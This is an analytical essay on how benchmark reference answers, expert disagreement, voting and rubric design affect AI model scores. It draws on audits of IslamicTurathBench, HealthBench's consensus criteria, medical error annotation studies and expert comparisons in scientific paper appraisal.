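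Before the main evaluation, the builders ran a pilot and sent questions back to the experts for any of three reasons: a comprehension question did not match its passage, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored poorly on the question, or two LLM judges gave the same response scores at least 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. After removing duplicates, they had 462 flagged questions. The experts left 350 unchanged and corrected 112, revising the reference answers for 78 and rewording 82. Most of the corrected questions needed more than one kind of fix, but none were deleted.

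The experts rejected about three flags in four, so they didn't just side with the models. The 112 corrections amount to 3.2% of the benchmark, but this is only a minimum for the share of faulty questions, because the 3,003 questions that weren't flagged could also contain errors.

The method misses a wrong reference answer when the models give the same answer. A researcher used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the questions, which people then filtered and edited. If that model misread a source and the people missed it, a later Gemini model might well make the same mistake and match the reference. The builders corrected 7.5% of the open questions and 7.0% of the comprehension questions, but only 1.1% of the multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice questions may have had fewer errors, or more of their errors may have gone undetected because only one of the three signals could apply to them.

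Corrections prompted by a model's low score will mostly raise that score, as with OpenAI's corrections for its Privacy Filter. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, whose low scores had served as a signal for corrections, later ranked first and second at 0.889 and 0.826. DeepSeek-R1 came third at 0.776.

The audit probably introduced some bias, but too little to have decided the order at the top of this table. The overall score weights the three question formats roughly equally, and on average 5.2% of the questions in each format were corrected. A model that went from zero to full marks on every corrected question would therefore have gained about 5 points, which is GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek-R1. The audit could explain that lead only if GPT-5.1 had gained the maximum and DeepSeek-R1 nothing. That is very unlikely, because DeepSeek-R1 would also have benefited from clearer questions.

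An inexpensive remedy is to mix some randomly chosen unflagged questions in with the flagged ones, without telling the experts which are which. If Gaben and colleagues added 200 and the experts found no errors, the error rate among the unflagged questions would very likely be below 1.5%, or about 45 questions. If the experts found ten errors, there would probably be about 150 among all the unflagged questions.

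### The 2024 study of label errors

The idea that correcting reference answers raises language models' scores predates these audits. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) studied four datasets in which annotators had marked whether a text was consistent with a source. In one example, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally wrongly labeled inconsistent with it.

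The researchers combined the predictions of four language models and took 160 examples from each dataset. Where the combined prediction differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing the prediction or the original label, then discussed any differences. They agreed on 75.7% of these examples before the discussion and 93.2% after it. By their final labels, 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

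GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with the corrected labels. A smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from 76% to 73%, and from second place to eighth out of nine on the study's main ranking measure. The researchers had trained it on other examples from the same datasets, with the original labels, so it had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Correcting plain errors therefore tends to raise a model's score, but may lower it if the model learned from those errors.

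This study has a more extreme version of the selection problem in IslamicTurathBench. Nobody rechecked the original label when the models agreed with it, so every correction moved a label towards the models' combined prediction, and none could lower that prediction's measured accuracy. Averaged over the four datasets, the prediction matched 71.6% of the original labels and 84.7% of the corrected ones.

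But for the 13-point gain to disappear, about 18% of the labels that the annotators and the models agreed on would have to be wrong. That seems far too high for matching labels that were produced independently. GPT-4o's score also rose, from 74% to 83%, though it wasn't one of the four models used to choose the examples. The size of the gain is uncertain, but it is fairly safe to say that scores rose. The models are long out of date, but it is still useful to know that an error in the references can look like an error by the model.

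### A second person, scored like a model

A builder can check the quality of the reference answers by asking another person to take the test. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, did this for IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. One specialist wrote all the questions and reference answers, so there were no answers to merge. A second person answered 180 of the questions from the same passages, without seeing the references, and Pall graded those answers with the program that graded the models.

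The program first looks for an exact match, then for sufficiently similar wording, then for an identical set of numbers. For questions about whether two passages contradict each other, it compares the opening "yes" or "no". The second person scored 86.1%, or 155 out of 180.

| Task | Questions | Agreement with the reference | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a rule | 63 | 92.1% | 5 |
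| Calculation | 44 | 81.8% | 8 |
| Spotting contradictions | 35 | 80.0% | 7 |
| Dates and order of events | 38 | 86.8% | 5 |

Pall checked all eight calculation mismatches by hand and found the two answers equivalent in every case. They differed only in things like currency symbols, units, date format or how much working they showed. Showing the working can easily make a correct answer fail, because the extra numbers aren't in the reference. For example, if the reference is "Rs. 5,500 crore" (a crore is ten million), an answer that also includes the 11,000 crore and the 50% it was calculated from doesn't match. So the second person scored 81.8% on the 44 calculations, although all of them were right in substance.

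Accepting those eight answers would raise overall agreement from 86.1% to 90.6%, so format accounts for about a third of the 25 mismatches, and probably more. Pall reports a kappa of 0.712 on the contradiction task, but with 80% agreement on a yes/no question, kappa can't be higher than about 0.62. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the kappa must come from a more lenient reading of the same answers, and at least two of the seven mismatches on that task weren't real differences of opinion either.

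In a separate test, a person with no background in finance or law answered 60 of the harder questions and scored 80.0%, with only 9 of 16 calculations marked correct. Some of the other seven were surely wrong, but the grading program rejected eight correct calculations from another person and may have rejected a few of this person's too. Treating 80.0% as the human level would be a mistake, both for this reason and because it comes from only one person.

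Format affected the models' scores much more unevenly than the revision of Humanity's Last Exam did. Pall scored the same responses from twelve models with the matching program and with an LLM judge. Scores ranged from 75.1% to 89.7% with the program and from 87.2% to 94.8% with the judge, and the two rankings were not positively correlated (−0.27, which could easily be chance with twelve models). Gemini 2.5 Pro came tenth with the program and first with the judge. The judge was a small model that can also make mistakes, and it agreed with a larger judge on only 79.9% of the responses both graded. Even so, Pall shows that sound reference answers can still produce an unreliable ranking if the matching program is too literal.

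### Dropping the disputed questions

Builders can also avoid arguments over the right answer by deleting any question that causes one. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) describes a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, such as facts about a singer who is famous only in Sweden. Native speakers wrote questions with one short answer each, and other annotators reviewed them. Two more people then answered each question. The builders dropped a question if either person thought the original answer was wrong, or if an ambiguity had led either of them to a different answer. The only change they allowed at this stage was adding equivalent answers, such as "four" for "4".

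A question therefore stays in only if three people accept its answer, and a model gets credit for exactly matching any listed form of that answer. The extra forms can only raise a model's score. The deletions can raise or lower it, and they also change what it measures. The score now covers only the questions that two other speakers found clear and answered in the same way, rather than all the questions a native speaker thought worth asking. Some of the deleted questions will have been bad, but others may have had a correct answer that one of the two people didn't know, and the benchmark is supposed to test obscure local facts.

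The effect on MultiLoKo's scores is probably small. Hupkes and Bogoychev commissioned about 550 questions per language to end up with 500. The best model in their paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%. If it had answered only 10% of the 50 dropped questions correctly, its score on all 550 would have been about 32%. But the number of dropped questions could differ between languages, which could affect one of the benchmark's main results, the gap between a model's best and worst language. Publishing the number for each language would show whether some of that gap comes from the filtering.

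The revision of Humanity's Last Exam makes it possible to compare deleting a set of questions with repairing it. The last column below estimates what the score would have been if the team had deleted the questions whose wording or answer it changed, assuming these made up 26% of the exam.

| Model | Original | Changed questions repaired | Changed questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | about 48 |
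| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | about 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | about 36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | about 24 |

Gemini's score is nearly the same whether the team repairs or deletes the faulty questions, but Grok's is 5 points lower with deletion. Grok trails Gemini by about 19 points after repair and 24 after deletion. Deletion often makes a test easier, but it would make this one harder because so many of the faulty questions are easy once repaired.

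Deleting questions can also change the mix of subjects. Among the questions that didn't pass unchanged, the reviewers could usually judge the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine, and found 37% and 38% of them wrong, respectively. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers as uncertain. Removing the 689 uncertain questions would therefore tilt the exam further towards mathematics and biology, and a model could move up the ranking just by being good at those subjects. Zhai and colleagues kept and labelled the uncertain questions, so anyone can report a score with and without them.

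## HealthBench and medical answers: one physician's criteria and shared criteria

Reviewers of an exam question can only keep, repair or drop its reference answer. With a rubric, they can judge each criterion separately and keep only those that several experts accept. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark released in May 2025, OpenAI reports scores both on all the criteria its physicians wrote and on a smaller set that at least two physicians validated. Models score far higher on the smaller set, but physician agreement is probably not the only reason.

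### How HealthBench scores a response

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for grading the replies. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover matters such as which facts to include and whether to avoid jargon (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

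Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the response meets it. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose someone writes that their father has a sudden, severe headache. The rubric might give 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about weakness or confusion and 4 for using plain language, and subtract 8 for recommending aspirin, which could make a bleed worse. A response that only advises emergency care in plain language earns 14 of the 20 positive points, or 70%. If it also recommends aspirin, it gets 6 out of 20, or 30%.

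A single response can score below zero, but the benchmark raises a model's average to zero if it is negative. GPT-4o's score of 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, may therefore have been negative before this adjustment.

Apart from the penalties, this score measures how much of the rubric a response covers, weighted by importance. A longer response has more chances to earn points and loses them only if it does something the rubric penalises.

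### Scores on the shared criteria

HealthBench has 34 criteria that each fit many conversations. They cover behaviour such as referring emergencies and responding appropriately when the facts are uncertain. HealthBench Consensus, which is a consensus set in the sense used so far, scores models on these criteria alone. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that it uses the 3,671 conversations that have at least one of these criteria with positive points.

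When OpenAI compared seven models for the release of GPT-5 in 2025, every model scored higher on the consensus set than on the full HealthBench. GPT-4o gained the most, 56.7 points (from 32.0% to 88.7%), and the thinking version of GPT-5 gained the least, 28.5 points (from 67.2% to 95.7%). The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 35 points to 8. Two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking swapped places, so the Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.81.

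OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) has newer scores. Because long replies can earn more points, OpenAI now adjusts for length. On the full benchmark, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The table's last column covers HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark.

| Model | Full, unadjusted | Full, adjusted for length | Consensus, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
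|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 95.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 95.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 94.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 96.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 57.0 | 95.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 55.8 | 95.1 | 55.7 |

All eight models score within 1.9 points of each other on the consensus set, and their order there is almost unrelated to their order on the full set. Tau between the two adjusted rankings is about 0.11. GPT-5.4, for example, ranks first on the consensus set and seventh on the full set. The score differences on the consensus set are so small that they are probably mostly noise.

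OpenAI thinks that even the full benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and it recommends HealthBench Professional instead. That benchmark has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, with a rubric that physicians developed for each case, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. So when OpenAI wanted a test that could still separate its models, it went back to criteria for individual cases. (For the later GPT-6 Astra, readers should use OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as revised on 22 September, when OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores for a misconfigured evaluation.)

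Models from other companies also have similar scores. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health, using the full rubrics. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically tied at 61.0% to 62.7%. Three LLM judges ranked the 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient judge gave scores about 12 points higher than the strictest, which is more than the gap between the first model and the fifteenth.

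Flathers and colleagues also found that the newest model in three families scored below its predecessor, and concluded that general progress in AI doesn't automatically improve conversations about mental health. Reply length could explain at least one of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 1.4 points below GPT-5.5, because they didn't adjust scores for length. In OpenAI's tests on the full benchmark, Sol was 2.8 points behind GPT-5.5 before adjusting for length and 0.5 points ahead afterward, because its replies were about a quarter shorter.

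### Is it the agreement or the kind of criterion?

The consensus set drops about a quarter of the full benchmark's conversations, keeps only criteria that several physicians validated, and replaces detailed criteria with general ones.

Most of the rise must come from the change in criteria, not the choice of conversations. Even if GPT-4o had scored zero on every conversation that the consensus set leaves out, it would have needed only about 44% on the others under their full rubrics to average 32.0% overall. That is half its score on the consensus set.

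The effect of agreement on scores is harder to separate from the effect of generality, because physicians tend to agree on general criteria, and a competent model tends to meet those criteria without knowing the details of the case. For example, physicians can easily agree that a reply should send a possible stroke patient to hospital, but they are less likely to all think of the same follow-up question about medication.

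Two results suggest that the level of detail matters a lot. First, OpenAI's length adjustment is 2.99 points per 500 characters on the full benchmark but only 0.20 on the consensus set. If OpenAI set these rates by how much extra length raises scores, additional text raises them about 15 times as much under the full rubrics. Second, GPT-5.1, whose replies were more than twice as long as Sol's, led Sol before adjustment by 8.6 points on the full benchmark but by only half a point on the consensus set. The extra text presumably contained details that individual physicians had asked for.

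The second comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports scores for two open models at different levels of reasoning effort. With more reasoning, the larger model's score rose from 53.0% to 57.6% on the full benchmark but fell from 90.6% to 89.9% on the consensus set. The smaller model's score rose from 40.4% to 42.5% on the full benchmark but fell from 84.9% to 82.6% on the consensus set. Its consensus score started about 15 points below the maximum, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the drop. More reasoning seems to help with the details of a case more than with general good practice.

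These results don't rule out that agreement itself affects scores. To measure that effect, OpenAI could ask two more physicians whether they would require each of the detailed criteria in a sample of conversations. It could then score the same responses on the detailed criteria that all three physicians would require and on those that only the original author would. If models did equally well on both, the generality of the consensus criteria would account for the high scores on them.

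### Agreeing on a criterion but not on whether a response meets it

*RubricsTree* (2026), which uses the shared criteria to train a model, describes them as "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". But two physicians can agree that a reply should recommend emergency care when necessary and still disagree about whether a particular reply did so clearly enough.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met the 34 shared criteria. Each case was one criterion applied to one response, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, and 30.0% of those about asking for more context.

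The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their verdicts, so a fair amount of their agreement would occur by chance. These figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.37. The HealthBench paper reports that physicians agree with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agrees with them about as well. Those lower figures probably come from a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

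We can use these verdicts to change the rule for agreement while keeping the responses and criteria fixed. If we treat every case as having two graders, responses meet about 66% of criteria when both physicians must accept, 88% when either is enough, and 85% when we exclude the cases where they disagree. As in the earlier pass/fail example, the result depends on whether disputed cases are counted as failures or excluded. This effect is separate from the jump on the consensus set, where the criteria changed.

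Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. If a user doesn't give a child's age, for instance, one physician may accept general advice while another thinks the model should have asked. But when the medical evidence is unclear, both can reward a reply that says so.

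However, this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, as does the overall quality of the response. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the particular case, and treat it as noise in physicians' judgment. That overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for whether a response is better or worse. If both physicians pass one response and fail another, the difference counts towards the 81.8% even though they agreed both times. Judging by how often pairs of physicians split, actual disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation, which is still a lot for criteria that physicians had already accepted.

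### Physicians' own answers score poorly

HealthBench also includes responses written by physicians. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, considered using them as reference answers for a system that writes rubrics automatically. They reported, without giving the scores, that the responses "do not score highly" under HealthBench's "own expert-authored rubrics", and decided to treat them only as examples.

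A physician's response could be just what the patient needs and still get a mediocre score, for example if it covers the four most important points in a rubric of eleven. Someone answering a patient normally picks the few points that matter most, while someone writing a rubric tries to list everything a good answer could contain. The scores therefore don't show that the physicians gave bad advice. There was a similar gap among the programming tutors, where an experienced contributor came up with less than half of what colleagues had listed.

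Tkachenko and colleagues may have made the problem worse by keeping only conversations with at least ten criteria, which they did to reduce ties between responses. Longer rubrics are harder to cover, especially in a short reply. OpenAI's length adjustment would help a little, adding about 9 points to the score of a 500-character reply, but it would be the same whether a physician left something out deliberately or forgot it.

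Some of the physicians' responses may also have been poor. The physicians may have written them quickly, or missed a warning sign that a model would mention. Researchers could check this by having other physicians compare the human and model responses without knowing who wrote them, and judge whether each missing point should have been included. Without such a check, the results behind headlines like The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* show that models meet these rubrics better than physicians do, but not that patients would be better off with the models' answers.

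### How a vote can discard a correct finding

The shared criteria in HealthBench record what several physicians want in an answer. When the task is to find mistakes in an answer, requiring several people to agree on each mistake can exclude most of them from the reference set.

For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 in which they had instructed the chatbot to include an error. Six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical experts read the responses section by section and marked factual errors. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each response, but the medical experts could rely on their own knowledge.

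Of the 1,741 sections where several annotators all saw some factual claim, they unanimously found an error in only six, disagreed about 402, and unanimously accepted the rest. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors too, and sent 834 sections to adjudication, mostly because annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Some adjudicators were general practitioners. The others were online workers who had passed a recruitment platform's fact-checking test, and these fact-checkers had to look for evidence. Most sections got one adjudicator of each kind. The general practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers in 596.

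The table shows how the original annotators scored against the reference set that includes the medical adjudicators' decisions. The figures are for individual annotators, not whole groups, so a coverage of 37% means that an AI researcher marked, on average, 37% of the sections that contained errors.

| Group | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students | 22% | 89% |
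| Medical experts | 12% | 80% |

These figures suggest that people who read a mostly correct text miss most of its errors, whatever their background. Coverage barely changed when measured against the fact-checkers' reference, at 35%, 23% and 11%. The figures don't show that AI researchers know more medicine than medical experts, because the groups read different sections and only the researchers and students had to look things up.

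The reference set also has weaknesses. The medical adjudicators first judged each section without considering the earlier comments and found an error 65% of the time. They then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and those who hadn't found an error judged again, with instructions to assume that the comments were correct. Another 20% of the judgments changed to "error" at this step. But the reference leaves out any errors in sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had accepted, because nobody adjudicated a random sample of those sections, so the true coverage could be even lower.

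When two medical adjudicators judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. But they judged that nearly every section in that sample had an error, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement.

The paper compares adjudicated references with a unanimous one. Despite its title, it doesn't test a majority vote, but we can estimate what a vote would do. Suppose three annotators from the same group read a section with an error, and each notices it independently with the probability in the first table.

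| Group | One annotator notices | At least one of three | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 75% | 31% |
| Students | 22% | 53% | 12% |
| Medical experts | 12% | 32% | 4% |

With students, a majority vote among three would keep 12% of the errors, fewer than one student finds alone, and a vote among five would keep about 7%. Majority voting helps when each annotator is more likely than not to be right about an item. The students are right about most sections because most sections are correct, but they are usually wrong about sections with an error, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those sections. Real errors vary in how obvious they are, so a vote would keep somewhat more errors than these estimates, and the "at least one" column would be somewhat lower.

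An example from the annotation guidelines shows how a majority could outvote an annotator who correctly finds an error. A chatbot response says that pork needs 6 days at 20°F to kill a parasite, 12 days at 10°F and 20 days at 5°F. Those times are in the wrong order, because colder storage should take less time. An annotator who reads carefully or checks the official table will mark the error, but two others might find the numbers plausible and accept them. The vote is then two to one that the section is correct, although the dissenter has the better evidence.

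A reference set that is missing most of the real errors can make a good detector score very poorly. Against the unanimous reference, GPT-5's detections had a precision of 2%, because it found five of the six agreed errors but also flagged about 200 other sections. Against the reference with medical adjudication, the same detections had a precision of 90%. Coverage fell from 83% to 71%, and F1 rose from 4% to 80%.

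GPT-5 had an advantage because adjudicators had reviewed its findings and read its comments. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran it nine more times without adjudicating the new results. Median precision fell to 82% and coverage to 67%. A Gemini model that was not used to build the reference had 83% precision and 59% coverage. Pooling did give GPT-5 an advantage, but a small one compared with the effect of the missing errors.

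The same problem probably affects other datasets. In MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about maternal and mental health, medical adjudicators reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators hadn't, and found errors in 78%. Some errors were trivial or outside what MedExpert's builders had meant to mark, such as a claim about stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

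For rare errors, then, builders should check a section even if only one annotator flags it, and have someone decide based on the evidence. They shouldn't accept every flag automatically, since 10% to 20% of the annotators' flags were rejected in medical adjudication.

### Ten physicians and a majority vote in German

Voting is less risky when the annotators can recognise most of the mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged short answers to questions from flashcards that German medical students use. The resulting benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions, each answered by five language models, for a total of 19,000 answers. The physicians could see the flashcard's own answer and marked each model's answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise.

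Mean kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, well above the figure of about 0.37 for HealthBench. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than deciding whether a long reply meets a general criterion. But the physicians agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.208.

All ten physicians rated 200 of the questions. For the other 3,600, two physicians rated each question, and the tenth also rated it if the two failed to produce a majority on any of the five answers. The reference label is the majority rating among the physicians who didn't abstain. The physicians never discussed their ratings.

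This procedure almost always yields a label, but the label sometimes reflects little consensus. If one physician says "correct" and another says "incorrect", the tenth physician decides. If one of the two abstains, a single vote counts as a majority under the rule as Philipp and colleagues describe it. The kappa and the range of the models' accuracy (17.8% to 66.0%) imply that two physicians would disagree on about 15% to 19% of answers. The tenth physician would therefore have settled roughly 3,000 of the 18,000 answers to the two-rater questions. A different tenth physician would surely have settled some of them differently, and each change would raise or lower a model's score.

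The vote also affects the comparison between physicians and LLM judges. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority label, while the kappa between two physicians was 0.612. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority of several people is less erratic than one person, so anyone will tend to agree with it more. Philipp and colleagues make the fairer comparison by testing each physician against the majority of the others, which gives 0.709, slightly higher than the judge's kappa.

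## Long scientific answers: models compared with each expert and with all of them

Three scientists can each correctly describe the weaknesses of a research paper without mentioning the same ones. In a study from August 2026, four models overlapped with individual experts about as much as the experts did with one another. The models scored higher against the three experts' combined answers than against individual experts, even though the combined answers gave them more to find.

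### Seven experts and 24 papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tests AI on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The researchers want to use AI to search the literature for microbes that cause cancer. The evidence on this virus conflicts, so experts had plenty to disagree about.

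Seven specialists in fields such as oncology, pathology and virology took part, and three of them answered a long questionnaire about each paper without seeing any model's answers. The questionnaire usually took more than two hours per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano answered the same questions, which included multiple choice, rating scales, "select all that apply" and free text.

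On the multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three experts agreed 92% of the time. But most of these questions had four options, and three people choosing at random among four would produce a matching pair 62.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha gave too much weight to single differences, so they designed their own scores. They may be right, since alpha can also be low when one option is nearly always correct, as "the paper did not examine this criterion" probably was for many questions.

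The researchers dropped the "select all that apply" questions because one expert would explain a verdict by the paper's appropriate methods and another by its inappropriate ones, while the models often selected every option. For the free-text comparison, they used 75 answers on which all three experts had written something. Typical questions asked for a study's limitations, or for the parts of its method that most affected the strength of its findings.

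### Two overlap scores

GPT-5 was the LLM judge for both scores. For the pairwise overlap score, it rated how well two responses to the same question matched, from 0 (no common points) to 4 (all the same points and nuances). The average over the three pairs of experts gives the experts' overlap with one another. To test a model, the researchers added its response to the three experts' responses and averaged all six pairs. A model unlike the experts would have lowered the average, but none of the four models lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

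Three of those six pairs are the same expert pairs as before, so the charts show any gap between a model and the experts at half its real size. This doesn't affect the significance test, which uses only the direction and rank order of the differences. With 75 answers, the test could still have missed a small gap.

For the combined overlap score, the judge again scored each model's response from 0 to 4, against a reference answer made from all three experts' responses. Most scores were 2 or higher, and the models didn't differ significantly. A 2 means a response has only some of the key ideas, and it needs at least a 3 to count as having most of them. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models captured most of the key points.

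A manual check of the 75 answers found that in 64 to 68 of them, each model left out something an expert had included. In 51 to 62, each model added something correct that no expert had mentioned, so even the merged list from three specialists was usually incomplete. The models might point out, for instance, that tissue stored in formalin and paraffin loses genetic material, which could hide a virus, while the experts were more likely to comment on the sample size or on missing information. Only the two smaller models introduced errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash in two answers and GPT-5 Nano in seven.

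### Why the combined score could be higher

Merging can raise coverage when a model is good at finding the points that only one expert listed, as in the earlier counterexample. That may have happened here, but the same pattern can appear even when coverage falls. Suppose experts A, B and C all name point 1, and A adds point 2, B adds point 3 and C adds point 4. A model names points 1, 2 and 3, along with two correct points that no expert mentioned.

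| Reference set | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100% (2 of 2) | 40% (2 of 5) | 57% |
| Expert B | 100% (2 of 2) | 40% (2 of 5) | 57% |
| Expert C | 50% (1 of 2) | 20% (1 of 5) | 29% |
| Average of the three | 83% | 33% | 48% |
| Merged list | 75% (3 of 4) | 60% (3 of 5) | 67% |

Any two experts share one of their two points, so their F1 with each other is 50%. The model's average F1 against individual experts is close to that, at 48%, and its F1 against the merged list is higher, at 67%. The cancer study found the same pattern. In this example, F1 rises even though the model's coverage falls from 83% to 75%, because the merged list is nearly as long as the model's answer and less of that answer counts as surplus.

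The pairwise score probably behaves somewhat like F1, because it measures how well two responses match each other. If an expert names two limitations and a model names those two and four more, the match is poor even though the model missed nothing. The researchers report that the models typically listed several observations where experts highlighted one or two. They give this as a reason the models overlapped so much with one another, but it would also lower the models' scores against single experts.

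The scoring instructions changed along with the reference, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from merging. For the combined score, the judge looked for the experts' points in the model's answer and took marks off for irrelevant or excessive text. It did not penalize extra points that were correct and relevant, and an answer that was "slightly more verbose than necessary" could still get a 3. A 4 was for an answer as good as the experts' answers "or combination thereof", so a generous judge could perhaps give full marks for matching one good expert.

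Results from other benchmarks also suggest that longer answers help coverage. *ResearchQA* (2025), a set of scholarly questions from 75 fields, found that coverage rose with answer length up to about 2,000 words. But better models may also write longer answers. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the expert references average 536 words, and nearly all the models wrote more. Models with longer answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.7), yet GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words, less than half the length of the longest.

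An LLM judge may also score answers higher for being long. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several LLM judges favored responses that had been padded with filler. Those judges chose the better of two responses, whereas GPT-5 rated overlap here, so it may not have had this bias. The cancer researchers checked GPT-5's scores against human scores, but only on two questions for the pairwise score and eight answers for the combined score. Six of the eight matched exactly, which is encouraging, but eight answers are far too few to rule out a bias.

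The researchers think the models combined the views of several specialists, because they found no evidence that any model matched particular experts more closely than others. But a long list of standard points would give the same result, and the researchers also observed that the models repeated much the same limitations from paper to paper.

The most useful missing number is an expert's own score against the combined reference. The researchers could compare expert A's response and each model's response with B's and C's combined, then rotate the experts. Scoring the same responses against B alone and C alone, with the same instructions throughout, would isolate the effect of merging. The responses already exist, so this would need only more calls to the judge. If the experts also scored higher against two colleagues combined than against one, the rise in the models' scores would be weak evidence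 of their ability to synthesise.

A model can score well on overlap and still disagree seriously with the experts about how strong the evidence is. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 for meeting the criteria for a cancer-causing microbe and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10, although the experts' totals across the 24 papers were mostly between 0 and 4. These two models still did no worse than the GPT models on combined overlap.

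### How depth of expertise changes a disagreement

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to look again at judgments on which they and an LLM judge had differed, whereas the experts in the cancer study never had to defend their answers. The study used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems answer computer science questions with long reports that cite the literature. The LLM judge checks whether a report covers the points in a rubric, whether its paragraphs are relevant and whether its citations support its claims.

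A language model made the rubrics by pooling candidate points and merging them into one list. When experts ranked rubrics for 25 questions, these merged rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, while rubrics written by people won 28%. The experts were told to value comprehensiveness, which favours a merged list.

Hwang and colleagues used two sets of questions to vary the depth of expertise. In the "near-expert" condition, four computer scientists chose 20 existing questions in or near their own area. In the "deep-expert" condition, those four and a mathematician each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The experts rated three reports per question. The table shows how often the experts and the judge agreed on which of two reports was better, or that the two were tied.

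| What the expert and the judge rated | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected content | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims fully supported by citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four ratings | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Hwang and colleagues see the rise on relevance as the strongest effect of expertise. But these figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs of reports, so the 11-point difference has a margin of error of at least 17 points. Kendall's tau for relevance was also slightly lower for the deep experts (0.23 compared with 0.26). The questions, one of the experts and one of the AI systems also differed between the conditions. I wouldn't conclude much from this table about the effect of expertise.

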